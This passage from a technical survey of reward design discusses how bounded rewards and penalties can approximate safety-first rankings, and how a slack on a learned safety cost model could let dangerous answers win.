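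Balogh also proves that a finite penalty can have the same effect as a veto if the agent's own values are bounded. If they lie between −M and M, any penalty above 2M is enough. This suggests a way to get much of the benefit of a ranking from an ordinary reward. The designer squeezes the task reward into the range from 0 to 1, for example with the logistic function, and adds w for every safe episode. The average score of a policy is then wS plus a number between 0 and 1. Lowering S by 1/w or more reduces the score by at least 1, which a higher task reward can never make up for, so the best policy is always within 1/w of the highest attainable safety. A weight of 100 thus gives the same guarantee as a slack of 0.01, however much the original task reward grows. However, squeezing makes high rewards almost indistinguishable. The logistic function turns 10 into 0.99995 and 20 into almost exactly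 1, so an agent would have little reason to keep improving.

The experiments on rankings, budgets and vetoes described here used simulated robots, games and small artificial worlds, and none trained a language model. Among the language-model methods covered earlier, CONCUR comes closest to a ranking because it prevents a secondary reward from favouring an answer with a lower main score. But its main score measured task performance, so its results do not show what would happen if safety came first.

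To rank answers by safety, a developer would need to choose a slack, the largest difference in learned score to ignore. With a slack of 0.4, for example, two answers would count as equally safe unless the cost model predicts that more than about 60% of annotators would pick the same one as safer. If 45% of annotators overlook a dangerous error, the predicted majority is only 55%, and the dangerous answer would win if it had the higher task reward.
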